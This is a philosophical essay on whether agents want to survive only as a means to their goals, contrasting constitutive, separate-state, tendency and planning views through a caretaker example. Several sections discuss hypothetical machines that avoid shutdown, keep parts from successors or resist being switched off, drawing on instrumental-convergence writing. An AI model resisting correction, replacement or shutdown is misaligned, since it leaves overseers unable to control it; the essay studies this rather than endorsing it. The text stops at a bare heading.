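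Finlay agrees that the goal and the belief can do what a derived desire is supposed to do, but he thinks no desire for the means is needed. On his account, to desire an end is to be motivated towards bringing it about, and this motivation consists in mental activity aimed at helping the end come about, which can be as slight as looking for a means. Finlay's example is Jason, who desires his brother's wife, Libby, but never acts on the desire. When Jason gets an offer of a job abroad, he counts the separation from Libby as a reason to refuse, and at once recoils from the thought. Even this brief weighing is a way of protecting the end, so it is enough to make Jason motivated towards it.

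Finlay concludes that being motivated towards an end just *is* being motivated towards what one believes to be the means. It seems puzzling that thirst could make someone put coins in a slot only because that is a strange way to describe what he is doing. If asked, he would probably say that he was getting a drink. Similarly, the caretaker dragging her desk across the room might say that she was making sure the catalogue got done.

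If Finlay is right, the goal and the belief are necessarily connected with being *motivated* towards the means, but not with wanting them. Cox's objection to the argument from necessitation doesn't apply to this connection, because the connection comes from what desiring is rather than from what rationality requires. Finlay holds that we can be motivated to do things we don't desire to do. He also believes, though he doesn't argue for it there, that strictly speaking, to desire something is always to be motivated towards it for its own sake. The caretaker would then be motivated to stay alive without wanting to.

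Smith and Finlay could agree about everything the caretaker thinks and does, and still disagree about whether to call the combination of goal and belief a desire. Smith's answer, that it is a desire, is closer to ordinary English. Most people would say that someone hurrying to the station wants to catch the train, even if she has no interest in trains. This usage isn't strong evidence about the structure of the mind, but the disagreement may only be about how to use the word "desire".

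### What "suitably related" adds

A person can have a goal and a relevant belief without connecting them, just as two directors who must both sign a cheque authorise nothing by signing different ones. Suppose the caretaker once calculated, for a report on staffing, that the catalogue probably won't be finished if she dies. She still believes this and would say so if asked, but when she looks up at the crack, she thinks only about the dust. It seems wrong to say that she wants to survive, and Smith doesn't have to say so, because her goal and her belief aren't suitably related. But he still needs to explain what would relate them.

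A derived desire doesn't seem to depend on conscious reasoning. In his exchange with Harcourt, Smith says that the coherence he equates with instrumental rationality can be local or more global, and has no special connection with reasoning. This seems sensible, since people who pick up an umbrella on a wet morning don't usually reason their way to it.

Reasoning from the goal and the belief may not be enough to create a desire, either. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard imagines a being who can work out the means to her ends but isn't motivated to take them. A caretaker like this could think "the catalogue won't get finished if the ceiling falls on me" and feel no inclination to move. She has connected her goal with her belief, but she doesn't seem to want to survive. Finlay would reply that if no part of her mind is working towards a finished catalogue, she doesn't actively want one then,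 although she may still be disposed to want it.

Cox suspects that Smith is trying to cover two different things with this phrase. It could mean that the goal and the belief *trigger* the caretaker's disposition to be rational, or that this disposition then *operates*. If triggering is enough, she might have a suitably related goal and belief and still not want to survive. If the disposition has to operate, the account risks being circular, because it would amount to saying that she wants to survive when her goal and belief are related so that she wants to survive.

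A defender of Smith could avoid the circle by describing the relation through its other effects. The goal and the belief might be suitably related when having both makes the caretaker ready to do whatever she thinks will keep her alive, and to give this the right weight against other things she wants. According to a 2007 blog post on Raz's article, Smith suggested in reply to Raz that this weighing uses a distinctive capacity to "multiply out" the strength of a final desire and the degree of belief in the means. The result is a derived desire of the appropriate strength, like the 7 calculated for the caretaker.

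Finlay reads Smith as holding that practical reason *generates* the desire for the means. That need not commit Smith to the separate-state view, on which the process produces a further state. If someone pushes two tables together, she makes a longer table, but it is nothing over and above the two she started with.

This does make the constitutive view less economical than it first looked. Besides the goal and the belief, the caretaker needs something that connects them, and she can have that connection on Monday but lose it by Tuesday. In *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, King (2018) asks a related question about how desires and beliefs combine in Neil Sinhababu's desire-belief theory of reasoning.

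If the mind stores the connection, the two views become quite close, because a lasting link that makes the caretaker's goal and belief work together to protect her life is itself something like a further state. The views still differ on whether this link could move her to do anything after the goal or the belief had gone. A separate desire could, but on Smith's view the link couldn't, because it only joins the goal and the belief.

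### What this means for the caretaker's survival

If the constitutive view is correct, the caretaker does want to survive. Her impersonal goal and her belief about herself together constitute that desire, although neither alone is a desire to survive.

We can then explain why she moved the desk by saying that she wanted to live, or by saying that she wanted the catalogue finished and believed she was needed for that. The first explanation is a shorter version of the second that leaves out what she wanted to live for. Treating them as separate reasons would count the same reason twice, which can lead to mistakes when she has to choose between her life and something else.

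Her desire to live also can't persist or change independently of her goal, her belief and the connection between them. Suppose she learns that her apprentice could now finish the catalogue almost as well as she could, which should weaken the desire. On the separate-state view, her mind would still have to revise the old desire, and might be slow to do so. On the constitutive view, no old desire is left to revise once she has taken in the news and connected it with her goal. Likewise, the only ways to remove her desire to live would be to change her goal, change her belief or break the connection between them.

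The case that her desire is only her goal and belief together rests mostly on the apparent absence of stray desires, since the arguments from economy and redundancy are weaker. Cox thinks the constitutive view is most plausible as a contingent hypothesis about derived desires, so it could be true of some agents and false of others. Two caretakers with the same goal and belief might see the same crack and move their desks equally fast, although only one has a separate desire to live.

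## The view that there is only a tendency to stay in existence

An agent might protect itself as reliably as the caretaker does without ever believing that it needs to survive. On the tendency view, such an agent tends to choose what keeps it in existence, but it has no desire to exist, even as a means to its other goals. The view is easiest to understand for a machine that chooses between whole courses of action.

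### A machine that compares whole plans

Suppose the seed store replaces the caretaker with a cataloguing machine called the planner. Each morning, the planner lists the courses of action open to it and simulates each one 1,000 times. It counts the simulations in which somebody finishes the catalogue, then follows the course with the highest count. The counts are the only results it keeps.

One morning there is a crack in the ceiling above the planner, and it has three options:

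| Course of action | Simulations in which the planner survives | Simulations in which somebody finishes the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 300 | 410 |
| Move to the window | 1,000 | 880 |
| Lock itself in the vault | 1,000 | 500 |

If the agent stays where it is, it survives in 300 of 1,000 simulations and finishes the catalogue in 270 of those. Someone else finishes the catalogue in 140 of the other 700. Moving to the window takes a little working time. The vault is as safe as the window, but the agent can't reach most of the packets from there.

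The planner moves to the window. If it meets a hazard like this every week, it will nearly always choose a course on which it survives. But the middle column is only for the reader. The planner doesn't record how often it survives, and surviving adds to a course's count only if it leads to a finished catalogue. The simulations do represent what happens to the planner, because a crushed machine can't write cards, but that doesn't mean the planner values its survival. They also represent the weather, which it doesn't value.

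The planner has the goal in step 1 of the argument but not the belief in step 2. It has never concluded that its survival makes a finished catalogue more likely, although anyone could work this out from its simulations. So it has no desire to survive even on the constitutive view, which requires both the goal and the belief. The caretaker does have the belief. The tendency view applies to her only if her goal and belief lead directly to action without constituting a desire, which is close to what Finlay thinks.

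### Plane tickets and pawns

*Instrumental convergence*, an article from the former explanatory website Arbital, makes the best-known argument that self-preservation needs no special motive. The discussion site LessWrong now carries the same text. A Social Science Research Council catalogue lists the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as the author and dates the LessWrong copy to 2025, but the text is older, since it describes machine learning "as of 2016".

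Yudkowsky imagines someone who wrongly concludes that everyone on a plane must enjoy buying tickets, since nobody gets on without buying one. This person expects that a passenger offered another ticket would probably buy it. But the passengers bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere and expected the ticket to get them there. They needed no extra "buy the plane ticket" module, least of all one that buys tickets without checking whether there is anywhere to go.

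Similarly, a chess program that always makes the move most likely to lead to checkmate will usually protect its pawns, and will sacrifice one whenever that makes checkmate more likely. So the fact that a program still has pawns doesn't show that it has a drive to protect them.

The planner would sacrifice itself in the same way. Suppose a faster machine arrives without a camera. If the planner hands over its own camera, it will never run again, but the count will be 950, against 880 if it carries on alone, so it hands over the camera. If its designers had added a bonus of 100 for courses on which it survives, carrying on would score 980 and it would keep the camera, even though the catalogue would be smaller. *Instrumental convergence* makes the same point about resources: a machine that valued them separately might hoard them instead of using them to make paperclips.

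These examples are good evidence against a final desire to survive, but weaker evidence against a derived one. Most people would say that the passengers did want to buy tickets, in order to fly. And a caretaker who wanted to live only for the sake of the catalogue would also give up her life if that gave the catalogue a better chance.

The Arbital text supports the tendency view more directly when it also claims that instrumental strategies are features of an agent's policies and not of its utility function, which scores outcomes. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* likewise describes a decision system that treats final and instrumental values as incompatible types, like two kinds of number in a programming language that never converts one into the other. The planner values finished catalogues and scores courses of action. Survival is just something that most of the high-scoring courses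 have in common, so it belongs in neither category.

### What Omohundro means by a "drive"

Omohundro's 2008 definition of a "drive" requires only a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, although the word suggests something like hunger. The planner fits this definition because it will protect itself unless its designers prevent it, even though nobody gave it that aim.

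Omohundro (2013) describes drives a little differently in *Rational agents have universal drives*. Writing about resources, he says that a rational system will develop "instrumental subgoals", which he calls drives because they appear in so many systems. Like human and animal drives, they are tendencies that will be "acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them". This wording suggests that a drive could still be there when the system doesn't act on it, as hunger is during a fast. But when the planner gives up its camera, nothing in it still favors keeping the camera, so the 2008 definition describes the planner better. The term "subgoals" also suggests a state that the system actually has, which a tendency doesn't require.

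### Dennett's chess program

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) quotes a criticism that the philosopher Daniel Dennett heard a designer of chess programs make of a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But according to Dennett, the program contained no explicit representation of any such thought. The designer could just as well have said that the program *wanted* to get its queen out early, and it would be equally puzzling how that description could fit a program with no such representation.

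Cummins describes several ways a chess program could come to bring its queen out early. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when it finds no good move with the others. If it rates moves by how aggressive they are, few opening moves will be good enough, so it will turn to the queen too soon. Or it might use poor tactics for controlling the centre, which strong opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins says that when poor tactics are the cause, neither the program nor its programmer thinks the queen should come out early, and that if anyone has that goal, it is the opponent.

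Whether the planner protects itself also depends on its surroundings. If the store promised to bring in an equally good machine whenever the ceiling destroyed the planner, the count for staying put would rise to 900 and the planner would stay under the crack. But the planner protects itself only when its simulations favour doing so, whereas the chess program brings its queen out even when this loses games. So the planner's tendency to survive looks more like a derived desire than the program's tendency to bring its queen out does.

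A machine could also have a fixed rule, such as "if someone reaches for the switch, roll away". Cummins argues that merely executing a rule doesn't amount to believing it, just as a rubber band stretches when pulled without believing that it should. Training could produce a rule like this by rewarding whatever kept the machine running. The machine would roll away from the switch even after finishing the catalogue, but the planner wouldn't. Both have a tendency to stay in existence, but only the planner's depends on what it predicts.

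### Wanting and being disposed to want

Robert Audi distinguished having a belief that isn't currently on one's mind from merely being disposed to form that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the first with Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous and goes on believing this while he is thinking about something else. Schwitzgebel's *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) illustrates the second with the number 112. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 isn't divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but most people were only disposed to believe it until they did the sum.

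The same distinction applies to desire. The caretaker wants the catalogue finished even when she is asleep. But when nothing threatens her and she has never thought about her own survival, she may only be disposed to want to survive, since she would come to want it if she noticed a crack. The planner is further from having the desire, because when the crack appears, it goes to the window without coming to want anything new.

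Schwitzgebel gives a reason to doubt that a desire has to be stored somewhere in the agent, so the planner might desire to survive even if "I survive" isn't stored in it. Someone who knows there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door also seems to believe that there are fewer than five, that there is cheap beer in the kitchen, and perhaps a billion similar things. She can't be storing them all separately, and Schwitzgebel sees no evidence for a sharp division between the beliefs she stores and those she could quickly derive.

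Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, adds psychological evidence that memory breaks information down, keeps fragments, and rebuilds the content at recall instead of storing it whole. Frise argues that if having a belief required a stored representation with exactly that content, people would have hardly any beliefs about things they weren't currently thinking about. Both arguments are about belief, but they suggest that storage is a poor test for desire too. A better reason to deny that the planner wants to survive is that survival has no value for it apart from the plans that involve its survival.

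### Is the tendency already a desire?

On action-based theories, to desire something is to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. The planner may want to survive in this sense. Its tendency to stay in existence covers ceilings, floods and off switches, and depends on what the planner predicts. If the planner learns that the crack is really above the window, it stays where it is. If something blocks the way to the window, it goes to the vault, because 500 is more than 410. An action-based theorist could say that anyone's desire to survive is just a tendency of this kind.

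Dennett's view of the mind leads toward the same conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that having beliefs is just behaving in patterns that we can capture by attributing beliefs and desires. He accepts that, on this view, a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs. The encyclopedia compares beliefs in this sense to the equator. We learn something true about a country when we hear that the equator crosses it, even though no line is painted on the ground there.

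Critics can reply that a desire should explain an agent's choices, not just summarise them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn Morillo, whose pleasure-based theory makes desires independent of action, starts from the idea that desires are "non-trivial explainers of action". The planner moved to the window because 880 was the highest count. If "the planner wants to survive" means only that it regularly picks courses on which it survives, citing this desire to explain the move is like saying that salt dissolved because it tends to dissolve.

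This reply isn't decisive, because dispositions can explain behavior. Owens (2014) holds that having a desire is just being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, and argues that citing such dispositions can explain what someone does, even causally. If we learn that the planner tends to protect itself, we at least know that its move to the window wasn't a fluke.

But the planner's goal explains more. Someone who knows that it picks whatever is most likely to get the catalogue finished can predict that it will avoid the crack, prefer the window to the vault, and give up its camera. Assuming that it also wants to survive improves none of these predictions. That assumption helps only an observer who doesn't know the planner's goal. Yudkowsky describes an observer in this position when he imagines finding superconducting cables on a distant planet and inferring that someone built them,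 without knowing what they were for.

The caretaker differs from the planner because a thought about herself helps explain what she does. She ignored the danger to the holder of post 14 until she realised that she was that person. The tendency view is therefore more plausible for the planner than for her.

### What the argument about machines needs

Predicting that machines will resist shutdown requires an assumption about how they choose, but not that they *want* to survive. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues against treating convergence as purely a fact about which plans work, since predicting bad outcomes requires assuming something about how an AI tends to select plans. For example, if a machine had the planner's simulations but picked at random among courses with a count of at least 400, it would stay under the crack one time in three.

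Survival also has to be part of the *best* course of action, not just helpful. Yudkowsky points out that paying him $20,000 for a plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but paying someone else $400 would be smarter. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad describes the convergence claim about power as the claim that many agents will find power conducive to their goals "and hence will pursue" it. The word "hence" marks an inference from what is valuable to have to what is rational to pursue, and Gallow identified a gap between the two.

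If both assumptions hold, a tendency is enough to make the machine avoid shutdown whenever shutdown would hurt its goal, even if its designers gave it no survival instinct. The website If Anyone Builds It says that a superintelligent AI "would like to survive" even without such an instinct, because its goals would probably go unachieved if it didn't survive. That reason supports the prediction that the AI would avoid shutdown, whether or not "would like" is literally true.

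Other conclusions need more than the planner's tendency. After the planner writes the last card, every course of action has a count of 1,000, so it doesn't prefer the ones in which it survives. To predict that a machine will go on protecting itself after reaching its goal, we must assume it has a lasting state, such as a stray desire or a fixed rule. The planner will also never reduce the catalogue's chances in order to stay in existence. A machine would do that only if survival had some weight of its own, like the bonus of 100.

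The difference also matters to engineers who want to make a machine safe to switch off. If the machine had a separate desire to survive, they might be able to find and remove that desire without changing the machine's goal. The planner has no such desire to remove. If they forbid it to move to the window, it moves to the vault instead. To stop it protecting itself, they would have to change its goal, its predictions, the way it chooses, or its situation, for instance by promising a replacement.

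Real agents can't compare whole plans as thoroughly as the planner does. A job with ten stages and ten options at each can be done in ten billion ways, and simulating each one 1,000 times would take ten trillion simulations. An agent with limited time has to make some decisions early, perhaps including "keep running until Friday", and plan the rest around them. If it made that decision, it would have a state directed at its own survival, though this might be a plan and not a desire.

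## The view that the derived state is an intention or plan

Suppose the caretaker notices the crack on Monday morning, but the porter can't help her move the desk until Wednesday. By lunchtime she has decided to move it to the window, and she hardly thinks about the ceiling for the next two days. Like a machine that has settled on running until Friday, she is in a state that will direct what she does later. On the planning view, this state is an intention. Means-end reasoning takes her from wanting the catalogue finished to *intending* to move the desk, and she doesn't need a desire to move it in between.

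### Chan's case against derived desires

The philosopher David Chan argued for a radical version of this view in 2004. He thinks the notion of an extrinsic desire, his term for a derived desire, is redundant. He argues that such a desire has no motivational role of its own, that no other role requires it, and that reason does not generate it. He also argues that intention better explains how people come to pursue means.

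Chan defines a desire as an attitude that comes with a "desirability characterization", roughly a description of what makes its object worth wanting. If we ask the caretaker what is desirable about surviving, she can only talk about the catalogue. So on this definition it is at least natural to say that she has one desire, for the catalogue.

The claim about motivation resembles the redundancy argument that Smith and Cox use. One reply to that argument is that the derived desire links the goal to the action, but this reply is weaker against Chan, because on his view an intention already does this. If the caretaker's intention to move the desk leads her from her goal to the action, she does not also need a desire to move it.

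His claim about reason conflicts with the usual view that reasoning about means automatically produces derived desires in rational beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that view is relatively uncontroversial, at least among philosophers who treat desires as parts of a causal network. The caretaker's Monday morning is consistent with both accounts, since she thought about the crack and reached a decision, and if a desire to move the desk arose on the way, she may not have noticed it.

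In his 2016 book *Action Reconceptualized*, Chan still denies that there are derived desires. He also claims that all intentions come from practical reasoning and that people do intentionally only what they intended to do. In a review, Saemi objects that this leaves out too much, because it makes habitual actions and actions against one's better judgment merely "non-intentional". Saemi borrows R. Jay Wallace's example of a man who knows he shouldn't be drinking but seeks out the last liquor store still open in the city. The man has to plan to do this, not just crave whisky, so he seems to have an intention that his own reasoning opposed.

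Chan also holds that knowingly doing something amounts to intending it. This is a problem when the caretaker moves the desk only to protect the packets and her survival is a side effect, because Chan would have to say that she intends to survive. Saemi's better test is whether a person would adjust her actions in similar situations to ensure the result. If the packets were already in the vault, this caretaker would leave the desk under the crack, so she isn't aiming at her survival.

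Saemi also points out that Chan seems to bring back the derived desires he had rejected. Chan tries to explain the moral difference between a bomber who kills children to demoralise the enemy and one who foresees that children will die when he bombs a munitions plant. His explanation relies on what each bomber desires, and his principle mentions desiring a bad effect "as means".

### What intentions add

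Chan accepts Michael Bratman's theory of intention, but one can accept it without denying that derived desires exist. Bratman claims that intentions do things that desires don't.

Someone who intends to do something has settled the question of what to do. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) discusses Bratman's example, in which he wants most to go to the Tanner library but is still seriously considering a concert. If he intended to go to the library, he would normally have stopped considering the concert. Similarly, the caretaker preferred the window for most of Monday morning but did not stop considering the hall until lunchtime.

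People also tend not to reconsider an intention once they have formed it. On Tuesday the caretaker doesn't compare the window with the hall again, though she would if a builder told her that the crack ran above the window too.

People also have to keep their intentions consistent. The caretaker can reasonably want the desk by the window and also want it in the hall, but she can't rationally intend to put it in both places at two o'clock on Wednesday. According to a review of Bratman's later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, plans also have to make sense given what the planner believes. If the caretaker thinks the desk is bolted to the floor, she can wish it were by the window, but it would be a mistake to intend to carry it there.

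Finally, intentions prompt more reasoning about means. Once the caretaker has decided on the window, she has to work out where to plug in the lamp and who will take the other end of the desk. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) describes plans as both posing such problems and ruling out some solutions. The porter is free at nine and at two, but she is already seeing the director at nine, so she considers only two o'clock.

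The planner in the last section needs little of this, but the caretaker would have no time for her packets if she compared every course of action again each morning.

An intention can exist well before anyone acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book. The caretaker is in the same position on Monday afternoon.

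But she also has attitudes to means that she doesn't intend to take. She decided against the hard hat, but she may still be pleased to find one on her chair on Tuesday, since it would improve her chances a little. She also wants the ceiling to hold until Wednesday, but she can't intend that, because she can do nothing about it. Both look like derived desires without intentions. As Saemi says, a person can rationally want something and do nothing to get it, whereas an intention involves at least a commitment to carrying it out.

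Chan could reply that she wants only the catalogue and believes that the hat and a sound ceiling would help. That may be right, but it explains her attitude to these means without mentioning intention. Smith gives the same explanation but is willing to call the result a desire. The planning view is much more convincing about means that people have chosen than about means in general.

### Can the caretaker intend to survive?

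The caretaker can intend to move a desk, wear a hat or see a doctor. It is less clear whether she can intend to *survive*, since surviving isn't something she does. Malle and Knobe (2001) found that when people state their intentions, they nearly always mention an action of their own. They discuss the exception "I intend to be the next president", which listeners may take to mean that the speaker really wants the office and will do everything he can to get it.

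If "I intend to survive" works the same way, it means that the caretaker wants to survive and will do what she can to survive. This is awkward for Chan, because the paraphrase contains the desire he hoped to replace.

Perhaps people can intend outcomes as well as actions. Sinhababu's example is a basketball player who shoots from behind halfcourt just before time runs out. He knows he will probably miss, but his teammates would be upset if he said afterwards that he hadn't intended the ball to go in. If he can intend the ball to go in, the caretaker can presumably intend her own survival when she moves the desk.

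On a quiet morning, though, she expects to be alive this evening whatever she does, so an intention to survive the day would settle no question and prompt no planning. A planning theorist could say that she instead has a *policy*, a general intention to do a certain kind of thing whenever a certain kind of situation comes up. For instance, she might intend to leave any room in which plaster is falling. This policy is about her own actions, and she can have it for years without needing to act on it.

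One policy won't cover gas leaks, floods and lorries. She could have a policy for each, but suppose the store gets a new fumigation machine, and she works out that it could kill her and stays away from it. None of her existing policies covered the machine. She extended them by asking what would keep her alive, so her survival seems to be guiding her after all.

She might therefore have a standing aim, such as staying alive until the catalogue is finished. This aim does much of what Bratman says intentions do. Because of it, she rules out a motorcycling holiday and thinks about ceilings, and she doesn't reconsider it every morning. It also has to fit her beliefs. If she learns that she has a month to live and the catalogue needs a year, she can no longer intend to live until it is finished, though she might still want to.

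On an action-based theory, a standing aim like this is hard to distinguish from a desire to survive. One difference is that desires come in degrees, whereas an agent either has an aim or doesn't. When the apprentice has learned enough that the caretaker's survival adds only five percentage points to the catalogue's chances, the formula used earlier lowers the strength of the caretaker's desire to live from 7 to 0.5.

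### How software stores plans separately

Computer scientists have built programs on Bratman's theory. In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack described the modules of such a program. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture* (1991) then formalized many parts of the theory, giving intention equal status with belief (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). Their *BDI Agents* (1995) explains why a program needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires.

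Rao and Georgeff argue on practical grounds that a program should store its current course of action, which is its intention, and reconsider it only occasionally. If the program reconsiders everything whenever something changes, it may spend so long calculating that the world changes again, but if it always finishes what it started, it may carry on after its plan has stopped making sense. They add that a program could work out its objectives afresh whenever it needs them, without storing them as desires.

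One of their examples is OASIS, an air traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, with up to seventy or eighty of these agents running at once. One agent decides the landing order. It keeps to that order, even if the wind changes, until all the aircraft have landed or it no longer believes that the next one can arrive on time.

Suppose the seed store has a robot of this kind. The only entry in its list of desires is a complete catalogue. It is halfway through drawer nine when its battery falls to 19%. One cycle of the program might then go like this:

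1. The program reads the event "battery below 20%" and looks for plans that this event triggers. It finds two, recharging and fitting a spare battery. There is no spare, so recharging is the only option.
2. It selects recharging.
3. It adds recharging to its intentions, with "reach the charger" as the first subgoal, and suspends its work on drawer nine.
4. It carries out one basic action, which is to put down the packet it is holding.
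5. It adds new events to its queue. The porter has just brought in another box.
6. It deletes any desires and intentions that it has fulfilled or can't fulfil. There are none yet, so it starts the next cycle.

The robot now has the subgoal of reaching the charger, but it has stored this with its intentions. Its list of desires hasn't changed.

"Keep the battery charged" is a *maintenance goal*, a condition to keep true rather than a result to reach once. Such goals need special treatment in this design, because if the robot stored "battery at 90%" as an ordinary goal, it would delete the goal in step 6 once the battery reached 90%, and nothing would make it recharge next time.

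One solution is to rely on the recharging plan, which stays in the program's library and starts again whenever the battery runs low, like the caretaker's policy about falling plaster. While the battery is full, the robot has no desires or intentions about it. Rao and Georgeff regard the plans in the library as a special kind of belief, so the robot's only remaining concern for its battery is a belief about what to do when it runs low.

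The other solution is to keep "stay above 20%" as a lasting intention, with a condition for dropping it, such as the catalogue being complete. What else makes the robot drop it depends on how firmly it is committed. Rao and Georgeff distinguish agents that are *blindly committed*, which reject any change in belief or desire that conflicts with their commitments, from *single-minded* ones, which drop a commitment because of a new belief, and *open-minded* ones, which also drop it because of a change in desire. Suppose the store cancels the project and deletes the catalogue from the robot's desires. An open-minded robot stops maintaining its battery, but a single-minded one keeps recharging because it still believes that the catalogue is incomplete.

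These programs show that an agent can keep its plans separate from its goals, and that there are good engineering reasons to do so. But they are weak evidence about people, and calling a list "desires" doesn't show that the robot wants anything. Rao and Georgeff themselves say that a system described in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions needn't contain a separate data structure for each. They use separate structures partly because this makes the system easier to build and maintain.

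### Could an intention be a kind of desire?

Followers of Hume often deny that intentions are a third kind of state, separate from beliefs and desires. Petersson, for example, holds that intentions either reduce to beliefs and desires or are not an essential part of motivation. Robert Audi proposed a simple reduction in 1973. According to Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Audi's account implies that if you come to intend to mow a lawn, you come to want to mow it more than you want to do anything else. Bratman's library example is a good objection to this, because he could want to go to the library more than he wants to do anything else without having decided to go.

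Sinhababu's version is harder to refute. In an earlier work, *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008), he argued that action requires no irreducible states of will or intention, partly because a theory without them is simpler. His 2013 paper says what an intention is instead. Applied to the caretaker, it implies that she intends to survive if:

1. she desires that she survive;
2. she believes that the porter will come on Wednesday, and that moving the desk then would make her survival more likely; and
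3. if she believed the porter had come, this desire and belief would make her start moving the desk without any further practical reasoning.

The desire in the first condition can be derived. Sinhababu thinks a person normally intends every link in the chain from her action to her goal, so the caretaker intends that the desk reach the window, that she survive, and that the catalogue get finished. On this account, her intention to survive is a derived desire that is ready to produce action. If the account is right, the planning view is not an alternative to saying that she wants to live.

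Sinhababu also tries to explain the features that Bratman says desires lack. People seldom reconsider their intentions, but he thinks this needs no special explanation, because they seldom reconsider their beliefs either unless something prompts them. He attributes consistency to beliefs about the future. The caretaker expects to be moving furniture at two on Wednesday, so she doesn't plan to telephone anyone then. And desires prompt reasoning about means by directing attention. A man may know enough to work out how to get into his house without a key, but he works it out only when he is locked out.

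Michael Ridge had suggested a different Humean explanation, that an intention includes a desire not to deliberate further. Sinhababu rejects this because such a desire would direct the caretaker's attention to her own thinking. She would spend Tuesday checking whether she was deliberating, when in fact she gets on with the packets.

King, commenting on Sinhababu's later book, asks for a clearer contrast between intention and practical reasoning. The third condition depends on this contrast because it requires the caretaker to have no practical reasoning left to do.

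A planning theorist can also object that the explanation of consistency uses a belief that needs explaining. Suppose the window and the hall are equally safe and convenient, and on Monday the caretaker simply picks the window. Her desires for the two moves were equally strong before she picked, and they may be equally strong afterwards. Sinhababu can say that she now believes she will go to the window, but nothing in her desires or her other beliefs favours the window over the hall, so they don't explain why she believes this. The obvious explanation is that she has decided on the window, in which case the decision is something more than those desires and beliefs.

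Sinhababu could reply that picking the window made her desire for it slightly stronger. In his example of nearly equal desires, Tanya changes her mind several times between vodka and tequila on her way to the bar as her desires fluctuate. But someone who has picked a place for her desk and told the porter usually doesn't keep changing her mind like Tanya. A tiny difference in desire seems too small to explain this, so the planning theorist has the stronger argument here.

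Sinhababu's claim that intentions consist of desires and beliefs is only about human beings. He accepts that people could build artificial intelligences whose intentions fit Bratman's theory instead. So even if he is right about the caretaker, the robot could intend to keep its battery charged without wanting to.

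## Choices in which the views predict different behaviour

Someone who watches the caretaker drag her desk out from under the crack can't tell whether she wants to live, has a plan to stay alive, or just does whatever is best for the catalogue. To find out, we need choices in which these possibilities lead to different actions.

Imagine five seed stores, each with its own caretaker. All five caretakers want the catalogue finished, with a strength of 10. Their initials match the views that are true of them:

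- **Fiona** also has a *final* desire to live, with a strength of 7.
- **Connie** fits the *constitutive* view. Her desire to live is nothing beyond her goal and her belief that she is needed.
- **Stella** fits the *separate-state* view. Her goal and her belief have caused a further desire to live.
- **Tessa** fits the *tendency* view. She compares whole courses of action by how likely each is to get the catalogue finished, and attaches no value to her own survival.
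- **Paula** fits the *planning* view. She plans to stay alive until the catalogue is finished.

The ceiling is about to fall and will kill anyone under it. As before, the chance of a finished catalogue is 0.9 if the caretaker lives and 0.2 if she dies, so all five move their desks. Let's assume for now that they reason perfectly and take news into account immediately.

### When someone else could do the work

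Each store now trains a backup, who would have a 0.85 chance of finishing the catalogue if the caretaker died. The strength of a derived desire to live falls from 7 to 0.5, which is 10 × (0.9 − 0.85). That is still positive, so all five would move their desks if moving had no downside.

Suppose, though, that moving out from under the crack means closing the store for a month, which lowers the chance of a finished catalogue from 0.9 to 0.8. Without a backup, moving is still clearly worth it, because the chance is only 0.2 if they stay. With the backup, the chance if they stay is 0.85, so Connie, Stella, Tessa and Paula stay. Fiona moves, because moving is worth 8 + 7 = 15 to her and staying is worth only 8.5.

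Next, suppose the store finds a successor who has a 0.95 chance of finishing the catalogue, but it can afford only one cataloguer. The derived strength is now 10 × (0.9 − 0.95), or −0.5, so a caretaker who cares only about the catalogue should prefer to be replaced. But she can resign without dying, and so can Fiona, who would happily do so. The case tests a desire to *survive* only if being replaced ends the agent's existence.

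Such a choice is easier to arrange with machines. A machine that wants only a finished catalogue will give its parts to a successor, as the planner gave up its camera, because giving them up is worth 9.5 and keeping them is worth 9. A machine with Fiona's two desires will keep its parts, because for it keeping them is worth 16.

The machine's choice may depend on what it counts as surviving. Bostrom points out that software agents may be able to switch bodies or copy themselves exactly, so preserving a particular implementation need not be an important instrumental value for them. He suggests that continuity of goals might be a key aspect of survival for such agents. A machine like Fiona might therefore give up its parts to an exact copy, or even to a different program with the same goals, because it thinks it will survive in its successor. A better test would use a successor that finishes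 catalogues only because someone pays it to, and so doesn't share Fiona's goal.

In the last case, the caretaker has already finished the catalogue. Her survival can't help complete it, so her derived desire to live has a strength of zero. That makes her indifferent to the crack, but she might move her desk anyway. To get a clear prediction, we can give all five caretakers a slight dislike of lifting furniture, with a strength of 0.5. Only Fiona would then still move her desk.

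Real goals often have no clear point of completion. If a caretaker thinks there is a 1% chance that the catalogue contains a mistake only she could correct, her derived desire to live has a strength of 0.1, which is too weak to make her lift the desk. But if her goal is to keep the catalogue up to date as new seeds arrive, she may never finish, and then her behaviour differs from Fiona's only in the backup and successor cases.

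Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a more general test. Roughly, they say that an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good were it also guaranteed to cause that outcome. Their example is a robot that resists being switched off until it has fetched some coffee. If it were guaranteed to stay on anyway, it would not need to resist.

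If a perfect hard hat guaranteed that the caretakers would survive at their desks, none of them would have a reason to move. By this definition, all five intend to survive when they move, even Tessa, who attaches no value to surviving. If we instead guaranteed that the catalogue would get finished, but not that they would survive, only Fiona would move. This second guarantee separates a final desire to survive from a derived one.

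### Counting survival twice

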